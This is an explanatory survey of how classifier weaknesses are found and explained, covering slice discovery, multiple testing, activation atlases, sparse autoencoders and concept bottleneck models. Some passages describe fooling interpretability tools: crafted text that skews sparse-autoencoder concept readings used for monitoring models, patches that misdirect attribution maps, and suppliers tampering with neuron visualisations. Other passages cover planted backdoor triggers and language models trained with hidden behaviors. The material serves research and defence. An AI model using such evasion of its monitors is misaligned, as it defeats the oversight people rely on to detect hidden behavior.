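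**Group the inputs.** Domino looks for groups whose members have similar vectors and also similar mistakes. For an input with vector z, correct class y and predicted class ŷ, it measures the fit to group j by

P(j) × P(z | j) × [ P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j) ]^γ.

The program adds this up over all the groups and adjusts the groups to maximize the total across the data. If γ is 0, the groups depend only on how similar the pictures are. As γ rises, they depend more on the type of mistake, such as reporting a bird where there is none.

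To describe each group, Domino averages the vectors in it and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, which removes what all pictures of that class share. It then picks the closest match from thousands of candidate phrases.

**Test the description on fresh data.** The owner collects new inputs that fit the phrase and measures the error rate on them.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tried the first three steps on 1,235 problems, each with a known weak slice. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the slice's name or a synonym in roughly 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of weakness. When a false clue caused the weakness, the much simpler method of sorting photographs by their correct and predicted classes did better than Domino's grouping.

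### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A group of misclassified pictures can seem to reveal a weakness that the classifier doesn't have. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students. Each student looked at 12 groups of up to 20 photographs and wrote down where they thought an object-recognition model was weak. Some groups came from Domino, some came from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors.

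The researchers then looked for photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the model's accuracy for that type of object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
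| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions were wrong. An owner who acted on one of these might spend money collecting unnecessary data.

Coherence was a poor guide to whether a description was correct. When a student's description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the descriptions based on the two programs. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the programs favor errors when forming groups. Suppose a model misses 10% of stop signs, whether or not there is snow. A program might still group ten missed, snowy stop signs together and leave out the 90 snowy signs that the model recognised. Anyone looking at the group would then blame the snow.

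The students also disagreed with one another. Three of them saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups the programs produced. They agreed, for example, that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

### Newer ways to search

Some later methods bring in human judgment earlier. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studies toxicity classification, the task of deciding whether an online comment is abusive. Its method trains a small second model to recognise members of a slice, then asks a person to label the comments that model is least certain about. For the slice of comments that had drawn "disagree" reactions, the best version recognised members with 85.8% accuracy using 250 of a possible 12,504 labels. Slices about a particular group, such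 as women or Christians, were generally easier to recognise, probably because they contain distinctive words.

That is a large saving in labels, but people had defined all of these slices before the experiment. The result shows that an owner who has noticed a few examples of a slice can map it with far fewer labels, but not that the method can find a slice nobody has noticed.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tried to get more reliable explanations with *CB-SLICE*. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first estimate a list of named properties and then choose a class from those estimates. The method finds the properties that most affect the model's answers on the inputs it got wrong, groups the errors by the model's estimates of those properties, and reports which properties define each group. In one test, where a model had to add two handwritten digits,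 CB-SLICE found a group of errors in which the model had read the right-hand 3 as a 2 and so answered 5 instead of 6. By contrast, Domino's explanation for one group of misclassified photographs of women included the word "man", which at best restates the mistake.

Researchers usually score these methods by precision at 10, the share of a slice's ten most typical members that belong to the weak group the researchers already know about. Across four data sets, CB-SLICE scored between 0.78 and 1.00, and Domino scored between 0.41 and 0.86 on the same models. However, the lists of properties always included the ones needed to describe the known weakness. An owner who doesn't know the classifier's weakness can't count on that, and Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or inaccurate lists may make the method less effective.

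Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, extended Domino to use the written reports and technical records that hospitals often have as well as images. They trained chest X-ray classifiers with one of three planted weaknesses: a false link between medical devices and the diagnosis, a shortage of X-rays taken from the side, or wrong labels on some X-rays taken from the front. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives the average precision at 10 for some of the combinations they tried.

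| What the search used | False link | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Images and technical records | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Reports and technical records | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Technical records | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No grouping, all errors together | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The technical records were very useful for the rare view because they include the direction from which each X-ray was taken. They were much less useful for wrong labels, where more than half of the searches that used only these records found no valid slice. The scores also somewhat overstate how useful the program would be in practice. It could return up to five slices, and Liu and colleagues scored the one that best matched the planted weakness, but an owner wouldn't know which one that was.

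*GH-ESD* reverses the usual order by starting with descriptions. A language model suggests conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", and adds others based on captions of the owner's images. A second model then scores how well each object fits each description, from 0 to 1. The program keeps a description if errors become more common as the fit improves. For example, it kept "dumpsters that look like trucks" but rejected "very distant cars" because the errors followed no steady trend.

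Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared their method with HiBug2, which tags objects and tries out combinations of tags. Their method scored 0.73 for precision at 10, and HiBug2 scored 0.63. Their method produced 102 slices, 74% of which were relevant to a known weakness, while HiBug2 produced 3,666, of which 36% were relevant. When building the test, the researchers replaced the models' other errors with correct answers. This makes scoring cleaner, but a real classifier's errors would include many that fit no pattern.

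### The more slices, the more false alarms

A program that compares thousands of groups will find some that look weak by chance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, shows that if each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Testing HiBug2's 3,666 combinations at the same 5% rate would produce about 183 false alarms on average, even if none were weak.

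If a classifier has an error rate of exactly 10% in every slice and its owner checks 1,000 slices of 20 inputs each, about 43 slices will have five or more errors, a measured error rate of at least 25%. On fresh inputs, the error rate in all of these slices would return to about 10%. Real weaknesses also tend to look worse than they are, because a weak slice is more likely to stand out when chance has added to its errors.

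The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 1,000 slices of 20 inputs, a slice would need at least ten errors to be flagged. This removes nearly all the false alarms but also most of the discoveries. A slice with a true error rate of 30%, three times the average, would have ten or more errors only about 5% of the time.

Less strict corrections allow some false alarms but limit their expected share of the reported slices. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) uses a related method called alpha-investing, which starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery. The owner doesn't have to know in advance how many slices the program will test.

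Fresh data is still the best check, because an owner who has narrowed thousands of slices down to five descriptions can test those five with only a mild correction for multiple testing. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes a search through language-model errors that found a slice, defined by three properties, with a 95% error rate. The paper treats such slices as candidates to test, not as findings, and warns that a high error rate for the combination isn't evidence that each property contributes to the errors.

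### A slice with 98.8% accuracy

*Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, November 2026) used Waterbirds, a collection of pictures in which researchers have placed waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. The classifier had to name the type of bird. It was right 76.3% of the time on average and 57.3% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background. Mansouri ran a search without access to the background labels and checked them only after finalizing the result. The search found a slice of the pictures on which the classifier was 98.8% accurate, a result that could easily be mistaken for a failed search for errors.

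But this search was designed to find pictures with low scores on a statistical measure, not errors. The score measures how much evidence about the bird remains after subtracting whatever the background could explain. A classifier could in principle get low-scoring pictures right for the wrong reason. About 97% of the pictures in the slice were landbirds on land, an easy combination. A separate search for high loss, run on the same classifiers, did find badly misclassified pictures. Their average loss was 5.8, compared with 1.0 for a random slice and 0.03 for the accurate slice.

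The difference between 57.3% and 98.8% is therefore not evidence against sorting errors. It also doesn't show that the accurate slice hides a weakness, because Mansouri didn't test the classifier on those pictures with the background changed. The search may have just found easy pictures, since the measure also falls when a classifier is confident, and a search that used a random direction instead of the difference between land and water found a slice that scored about as low. The result does show that a search can pick out a group by something other than its errors, and that the classifier can be very accurate on that group even when it does badly elsewhere.

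Another of Mansouri's experiments is better evidence that a classifier can have a weakness its errors don't reveal. A different Waterbirds classifier correctly labeled 92.0% of waterbirds on water. When Mansouri cut out the birds and placed them on new backgrounds, accuracy was 93.2% on water but 40.6% on land. The classifier had seemed reliable on this group because every picture in it had a water background, which helped the classifier.

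Sorting the errors would still have helped in this case, because the collection also contained waterbirds on land, and the classifier got only 42.3% of those right. If the collection had contained none, the owner could have discovered the problem only by making new pictures.

### Inputs that nobody has made yet

A slice search divides existing inputs into groups, so it can't reveal how a classifier handles kinds of input missing from the collection. Sorting the errors on ordinary malware, for example, would not have revealed Cylance's weakness to video-game text. A slice search also can't reveal errors caused by small crafted changes, since the altered inputs aren't in the test set.

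Rare inputs cause a milder form of the same problem. When Liu and colleagues raised the weak group's share of the test set from 20% to 30%, the results for wrong labels improved with every combination of images and records. Many real weaknesses would affect far less than 20% of inputs.

Starting with descriptions helps a little, because a language model may generate a description of a condition that is missing from the data, and the owner can then collect or create examples. But this works only for weaknesses that somebody can describe, which rules out many non-robust features. Zhang, Wang and colleagues accept that the data limits what their method can find and that its list of suggestions may be incomplete. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give users a false sense of security.

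An attacker can use these methods too. Domino needs labelled inputs and the classifier's predictions for them, but not its weights, so an outsider could run it on a publicly available classifier. After finding a weak slice, the attacker can send only inputs that belong to it.

An attacker who needs to get a particular input past the classifier has to move it into the slice by giving it the property the slice's members share. This works only if the property causes the errors and doesn't merely accompany them, which the attacker can test on a few inputs.

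## Can explaining the features predict the failures?

A slice search sorts inputs that somebody has already collected. An owner who understood what a classifier had learned could in principle also work out how it would treat inputs that nobody has made yet. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models produce their answers, have long hoped for this. The LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls the hope, in an early paper on language models, of explaining known safety problems, identifying new ones and perhaps anticipating those of models that didn't exist yet.

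A plausible explanation can be wrong. When students described the weaknesses they saw in Domino's groups of errors, about a quarter of the descriptions failed a check on new photographs. A fair test therefore has to start before anyone has seen the failure. Someone reads the explanation, names a property that should make the classifier fail, and only then collects or makes inputs with that property. The explanation passes if the classifier fails on them much more often than on similar inputs without the property. An explanation that can't pass may still have other uses, such as helping a doctor decide whether to trust one diagnosis.

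### Attribution and description

Attribution divides the credit for one answer among the parts of one input. The saliency maps that highlighted letters on chest X-rays are an example. SHAP is a common method for inputs made up of named measurements, and *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) describes it as standard for interpreting security classifiers.

Suppose a phishing detector gives web addresses an average score of 0.50 but gives one address 0.95. Fixing only the length at this address's value and averaging over everything else gives 0.60. Doing the same with only the share of dead links gives 0.70. The length therefore adds 0.10 if it is fixed first and 0.25 if it is fixed after the links, an average of 0.175. The links add 0.20 if they are fixed first and 0.35 if they are fixed after the length, an average of 0.275. The two averages add up to 0.45, the whole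 rise from 0.50 to 0.95.

This fully explains one score, but it doesn't show how the detector would treat an address with a property this one lacks. To predict that, the owner needs a description of what the network responds to across many inputs.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrates the difference with a classifier that sorts photographs into 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. A heatmap over the fuselage shows where the evidence was, but not whether the classifier used the shape of the aircraft, its markings or something else in the same place.

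Sharma looked for the features with a sparse autoencoder. The classifier's last feature layer divides a picture into 49 patches and represents each as 768 numbers, x. The autoencoder converts these into 8,192 numbers, z, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vz + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimize

(average squared difference between x̂ and x) + 0.01 × (average size of the entries of z).

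The first term makes z keep the information in x. The second penalizes activity, so only a few entries of z are large for any one patch. Each entry is a candidate feature, and a person tries to name it by looking at the patches that activate it most.

One of Sharma's features responded mainly to the windows of business jets and another to the windows of airliners. A third responded mostly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s, but sometimes to the area around the engine. An owner might predict from this that hiding the landing gear would make the classifier less confident that a plane is a 737. Sharma ran similar tests on eight features, blurring the relevant patches or setting the feature to zero, and compared the effect with that of doing the same to a random patch or feature. The eight were chosen partly because they were easy to interpret, so the tests don't show how much of the classifier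 people could describe.

### Noodles and piggy banks

Some descriptions have passed the test. An early case came from the activation atlas, a kind of map of a network's internal activity. It relies on feature visualisation, in which researchers choose a pattern of internal activity and adjust an image step by step until the image produces that pattern. People can then look at an image instead of a list of numbers.

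For *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), researchers ran a million ImageNet pictures through InceptionV1, an image classifier that won a major competition in 2014. They recorded the activity at one random position in each picture and arranged the million records on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then laid a grid over the map, averaged the records in each cell and made a visualisation of each average. To label a cell with the classes it supported, they used attribution on the internal activity, multiplying the activity h by the rate at which it changes a class's score:

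h · (gradient of the class score with respect to h).

The atlas shows which features the network combines. In a middle layer, the class "fireboat" draws on cells that look like windows, cranes and water. The window cells support "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat", which suggests how the network might confuse the two.

OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* describes a prediction that came from comparing frying pans with woks. Most of the differences in the atlas were sensible, such as woks being rounder and deeper, but noodles also counted as evidence for a wok. When the researchers pasted noodles into the corner of a picture, they fooled the network 45% of the time. Some other attacks that people designed from the atlas worked up to 93% of the time. The atlas also shows why adding a picture of a baseball can change the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

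These are real predictions, and an ordinary test would probably miss the noodle shortcut, since most pictures of noodles in a pan are presumably of woks. But covering part of a picture with anything might sometimes fool the network, so a strict test would also paste in objects that the atlas links to neither class. We also can't tell from a few striking examples how many guesses based on the atlas were wrong. The method is inherently limited too, because the atlas contains only activity that occurs in the sampled pictures, and an attacker can create combinations that occur in none of them.

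A second success involved CLIP, the network trained on captioned pictures. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a project led by Gabriel Goh, studied individual neurons in CLIP, some of which respond both to an object and to its written name. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, one "finance" neuron responds to pictures of piggy banks and to the text "$$$". That description is nearly enough to work out an attack, and the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making the finance neuron fire.

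An attacker can exploit the same weakness with pen and paper. The Decoder reports that CLIP identified an apple as an iPod when the picture included a handwritten note that read "iPod". The attacker doesn't need weights, gradients or repeated queries, and only has to know that CLIP treats words as evidence about objects. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI considers the weakness peculiar to CLIP and a result of training on text and images together, so a classifier trained only on labelled pictures may not have it.

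### Reading an attack from the weights

Both of those discoveries began with pictures that activated parts of the network. In 2024, Pearce and colleagues showed that for one kind of network the weights alone can be enough. Most networks pass their sums through functions that bend or cut off the result, and this makes the weights hard to interpret. A bilinear layer instead calculates two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them together. With one such layer, the score for a class has the form

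λ₁(u₁ · x)² + λ₂(u₂ · x)² + …

where x is the input, each u is a fixed pattern and each λ is the pattern's weight. The patterns are at right angles to one another, so changing the input along one of them leaves the other terms alone.

An owner can display each pattern as an image and see what raises or lowers the score. For example, if λ₁ is 0.5 and u₁ · x is 2, the first term contributes 2 points. Adding one unit of the pattern to the input raises u₁ · x to 3 and the contribution to 4.5. Pearce and colleagues used this understanding to craft inputs that fooled image classifiers, without first collecting errors. This is the clearest case of an explanation leading directly to a failure, but the researchers had chosen a type of network that allows it. The quadratic network for telling two spheres apart was similarly easy to analyse. With several bilinear layers, the formula contains higher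 powers of the input and no longer splits into separate patterns.

### Predicting errors one input at a time

*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) predicts failures in a different sense, using a sparse autoencoder to estimate whether CLIP will classify each incoming picture correctly. The autoencoder turns CLIP's internal activity into 49,152 possible features, and the program keeps the 300 strongest. A five-layer network then uses these to label CLIP's answer as correct, an ordinary error, an error caused by a corrupted picture, or an error caused by an attack.

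The table shows how often several such programs ranked a random error as riskier than a random correct answer. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the program uses | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts that people chose (ORCA-R) | 85.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |
| CLIP's internal activity, without an autoencoder | 77.6% | 68.2% | 64.6% |
| An autoencoder not adjusted using failures | 82.1% | 73.4% | 70.2% |
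| The raw picture (SuperMentor) | 91.7% | 80.6% | 77.6% |
| FailSAE | 93.9% | 85.6% | 81.4% |

Rewriting CLIP's activity as sparse features helped. But on ImageNet, two-thirds of FailSAE's advantage over the unprocessed activity came from a final training stage, in which the researchers adjusted the autoencoder using labelled failures. SuperMentor, which works directly from the image and doesn't explain CLIP's features, did nearly as well. The program that used concepts people had chosen in advance did worst on ImageNet.

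FailSAE's features are also less readable than its description suggests. Ma and colleagues took the 5% of features with the strongest average activity and looked at the ten pictures that activated each one most. For 25.5% of these features, the pictures shared a concept tied to a class, such as an acoustic guitar or a monarch butterfly, compared with 18.6% for an ordinary autoencoder. Some of the remaining features may represent a style that a person could name, which this count would leave out. Even so, nobody has described how the network that makes the final prediction combines its 300 features, many of which are unnamed.

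The program does show that CLIP's most active features are less often specific to a class when it fails. Of the 1,000 features most often active when CLIP was right, 703 were specific to a class, compared with 586 for ordinary errors and 627 for errors caused by attacks. When the researchers corrupted pictures of triumphal arches, for instance, a feature for the underside of an arch dropped out of the most active group. This pattern helps describe errors in general, but an owner can't use it to predict which kind of picture will fail next.

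FailSAE doesn't meet the standard set at the start, because the researchers trained it on corrupted and attacked pictures and tested it on new pictures altered in the same ways. It may still be useful as a warning system. By covering one region of a picture after another and tracking the predicted risk, the researchers used it to locate adversarial patches and correct 81.2% of the failures those patches had caused on ImageNet. However, the patches were aimed at CLIP, and an attacker who knew about FailSAE could try to fool both at once.

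### Maps that don't depend on the classifier

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a basic check for attribution maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned. A map that explains the trained network should then change completely. Maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, barely changed. These maps looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which any edge-finding program could do. Maps from other methods, including plain gradients and Grad-CAM, did change.

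Passing that check doesn't make a map trustworthy. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) describes small patches that made a classifier give a wrong answer while keeping the Grad-CAM map from highlighting the patch. In one experiment, a patch in the top left corner of the picture moved the map's highlight to the top right. An analyst who used the map to investigate the error would look in the wrong corner. The patches fooled the classifier at high rates, as ordinary adversarial patches did, and the technique also worked on a second method of making maps.

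Nobody has a full list of a real classifier's weaknesses, so it is hard to say how often interpretability tools miss one. Casper and colleagues got around this in 2023 by planting 12 flaws in an image classifier. Each flaw made the classifier give a particular wrong answer whenever a picture contained a certain trigger, such as a small patch or a visual style. The researchers could then check whether a tool helped people identify the trigger.

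They tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained the triggers. This made the test easier, since an owner looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't have such pictures, yet the methods often failed to highlight the trigger. They also tested tools that generate images of what the network responds to, which don't need examples of the failure. Even with the best of these tools, people picked the right trigger from a list less than half the time.

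Planted flaws are an imperfect substitute for accidental ones. The researchers chose triggers that people could recognise and name, which should make them easier to identify than a faint pattern spread across a whole picture. But an accidental shortcut may affect far more inputs than a planted trigger, which would make it easier to notice. The success rate on planted flaws is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all weaknesses that a tool can find, but if a tool misses flaws that people can name, there is little reason to trust it to find the rest.

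### Explanations that an attacker can change

A sparse autoencoder is itself a neural network, and people can craft inputs against it too. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) studied autoencoders that researchers use to interpret language models. In most of the situations they tried, tiny changes to the text could manipulate the concepts that the autoencoder reported without notably affecting the language model's own activity. They concluded that the autoencoders' readings may be unsuitable for monitoring models unless somebody finds a way to clean them up.

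Rajhans and Khawarev studied a related problem in classifiers that detect phishing and network intrusions. They changed the inputs by increasing amounts and measured how far the SHAP attributions moved. If D(ε) is the average movement for a change of size ε, and ε_max is the largest change, their stability score is

1 − average over ε of [ D(ε) / D(ε_max) ].

If the attributions move steadily as the change grows, the average ratio is one half and the score is 0.5. If they jump to their final position almost at once, the score is close to 0. XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up many decision trees, scored between about 0.06 and 0.16. Random forests, which average many trees, scored between 0.14 and 0.29. The test used ten sizes of change, starting at zero, so a model whose attributions moved all the way at the first step would score about 0.06. In the worst case, then, XGBoost's attributions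 had moved nearly all the way after the smallest nonzero change, about a thirtieth of a standard deviation per feature.

The score doesn't measure how far the attributions moved, so a model whose attributions never moved by more than a thousandth of a point could get the same score as one whose attributions reversed. Rajhans and Khawarev point this out and note that each figure comes from a single run.

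An unstable explanation can still be correct. The version of SHAP used for trees is an exact calculation. If a small change sends an input down different branches, the evidence behind its score has changed, and a faithful explanation should change too. But this means an analyst who has studied the explanations for ordinary traffic can't assume they will hold for slightly altered traffic, even when the classifier's answer stays the same. In one case, XGBoost kept almost all of its accuracy under an attack that was little more than random noise, but its attributions still drifted.

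A model's supplier can also tamper with its explanations. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) describes ways to alter a network so that the pictures people use to interpret its neurons become misleading. The researchers warn that somebody could use this to hide a model's discrimination against a minority group. A buyer who inspects only these pictures therefore has to trust the supplier.

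### Are single neurons readable after all?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Late in 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than this suggests.

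In October's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who worked on the CLIP neurons and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in one language model have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, counted separately. Roughly another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

According to Cammarata, much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that come to respond to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think it combined unrelated things.

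The essay's evidence about image classifiers is more directly relevant to crafted inputs. Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with newer design improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and now finds 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. If this is right, older classifiers were opaque partly because of their design, and superposition is a less likely explanation for why full-size networks fail on crafted inputs. The experiments on small networks would still show that superposition can cause such failures.

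Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the 90% figure a rough guide, since the figure depends on how many of a neuron's weaker responses one counts and what one considers a single job. But other groups have reached compatible results by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

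Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, not only what makes it fire. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name.

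*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, comes closest to testing foresight. AI agents studied neurons in a language model and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, and passages that nearly fit the description would be a harder one. More impressively, the researchers' system used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words and word fragments), which shows that the descriptions had captured something that held beyond the available data.

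They predicted a neuron's activity, though. To predict an error, the owner also has to know how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), researchers measured how many neurons a model has to keep active for each token to stay almost as accurate. That number rose as models grew, even though it fell as a share of all their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it went from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. If 3% of those 286,000 neurons had no explanation, more than 8,500 unexplained neurons would contribute to a single step. The 3% comes from a different model, so this only illustrates the scale, and the unexplained neurons might matter little. The same researchers plan to test Cammarata's 90% estimate but haven't done so yet.

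Shone and Dunlap's second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), gives better evidence that neurons can help find unknown problems. They examined language models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviors, and found that comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model helped an auditor uncover those behaviors. This planted-flaw test had some success, but the auditor had a copy of the model from before the flaw was added, and the owner of an ordinary classifier has no flawless copy to compare it with.

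Researchers also disagree about how to tell whether a feature is readable. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested the readability of features from autoencoders trained on image networks. They had a language model guess a feature's meaning from captions of the image patches that activated it, then use that guess to predict the feature's activity on other pictures. The usual measures of quality, such as how sparse the features are, did not correlate with the accuracy of these predictions or with one another. An owner who chooses an autoencoder by one of those measures may therefore not be able to read its features.

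Readable neurons wouldn't make a classifier safe. The function of CLIP's finance neuron is easy to understand, and it is also what makes the "$$$" attack work. A good next experiment would be to attack Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 and see whether people who had read its neuron descriptions could predict which small changes would fool it.

### Is foresight possible without an explanation?

People can foresee some of an opaque classifier's failures without being able to explain its features, so the argument often made that they can't is false if taken literally. Square Attack finds errors by changing randomly placed squares, and SuperMentor predicts many of CLIP's errors without explaining CLIP's features. An owner can also be confident that an ordinary image classifier will fail under small crafted changes, and can use its error rate on noisy images to estimate roughly how small those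 changes can be.

A weaker version of the argument holds up better. Without an explanation, an owner has trouble naming kinds of failure that existing tests don't cover. Somebody has to think of noodles before adding them to pictures of frying pans as a test. But a brute-force search can sometimes replace that insight. Suppose the owner takes 100 pictures of frying pans and pastes in one object at a time from a list of 1,000. A computer can run the resulting 100,000 classifications quickly, and noodles would stand out if they were on the list. The atlas saved the researchers some searching, but they could have found this weakness without it.

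Explanations become more valuable as the number of possible combinations grows. Testing every pair from the same list would take about 50 million classifications, and testing every set of three would take more than 16 billion. An owner who knew which objects the classifier treated as evidence for a wok could skip nearly all of these tests. An attacker with a gradient can skip them too, but the gradient yields only one altered picture at a time, and the owner still has to work out what the pictures have in common.

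A partial explanation can also make a classifier's owner overconfident. An owner who has removed the noodle shortcut and found nothing else odd in the atlas might conclude that the classifier is sound. But the atlas would still omit combinations of features that never occur in ordinary pictures, and adversarial bugs specific to one set of weights. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that non-robust features mean nothing to people, some of the features most useful to an attacker are the least likely to appear in an explanation that people find satisfying.

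A good explanation helps attackers as much as owners. Ashkenazy and Zini got past Cylance's antivirus product after its exception list gave them a rough idea of what made the network classify a file as safe. They didn't need a detailed atlas of its features. Keeping the explanation secret is little protection if the weights are public, because anyone can then study the network. The owner's main advantage is being able to study the classifier before releasing it.

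## How much of the accuracy can be explained, and is a readable classifier safer?

An owner who has a partial explanation of a classifier needs to know how much of its accuracy the explanation leaves out. One way to measure this is to compare the classifier's accuracy with the best accuracy a model could reach using only features that people have named. The difference is the accuracy that those features don't explain.

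### Birds and their named features

Researchers often study this question with CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Online workers recorded which attributes they could see in each photograph, such as a curved beak or a red wing, and researchers usually keep 112 of these attributes. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the workers' records alone. The best of them named the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

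Concept bottleneck models, the kind that CB-SLICE works on, are designed to choose a species only from their estimates of the attributes, so they should be limited to the same information. Yet the two designs tested scored 58.2% and 67.5% after training on the workers' records. They scored 72.6% and 76.9% after training on simplified labels, which give every photograph of a species the same attributes.

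The extra 21 to 39 points could come from real knowledge of the birds. A network can detect how curved a beak is, while the record only marks it as curved or not, and the network can use markings that nobody listed. The points could also come from shortcuts, such as the habitat behind the bird, or from non-robust features. All of these raise the score on held-back photographs, so the score alone doesn't show which ones are responsible. Finding out requires changing the background or attacking the classifier, then measuring how much of the accuracy remains.

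Poor data also explains some of the gap. Only one worker labelled each photograph, and the records agree with the simplified labels just 82% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as a rough reference point, not a ceiling.

They traced some of the remainder by limiting how much of the picture each attribute detector could use, then measuring how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the detectors' scores.

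| What each detector sees | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patches 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patches 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patches 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Using 33-pixel patches instead of the whole picture lowered attribute accuracy by 5 points and species accuracy by 29 points. Much of the species information in the whole-picture scores was apparently not evidence for the attributes the scores were named after. The comparison is imperfect because the patch detectors use a different network design.

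Even the patch detectors often responded to the wrong part of the bird. After training on the simplified labels, detectors for the body, wings and tail relied mostly on the head. In one of the ordinary designs, blurring the relevant body part lowered the attribute's estimated probability by only 0.034 on average, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

A bird's head is good evidence of its species, so this accuracy may well carry over to new photographs. But an owner who read "striped wing" in the explanation would expect, perhaps wrongly, that the classifier would struggle when a branch hid the wing. The researchers didn't attack these classifiers, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from non-robust features.

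Another weakness of comparing scores is that a readable model can match an opaque one without working the same way. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to imitate COMPAS, found that the imitation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the imitation could have used race even if COMPAS didn't, and finding out what COMPAS uses requires looking inside it.

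### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter measure. They turn an explanation of a network into a program that reads the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. A good explanation lets the program skip most of the computation needed to run the network on every input. If the explanation is incomplete, the guarantee is still valid but weaker, because the program uses the worst case for the unexplained parts.

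The test used 151 small networks that receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and have to return the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. According to the explanation, a network gives each number a weight, which grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by 1, and then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. With the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the weight, so the network should return 50 by a narrow margin.

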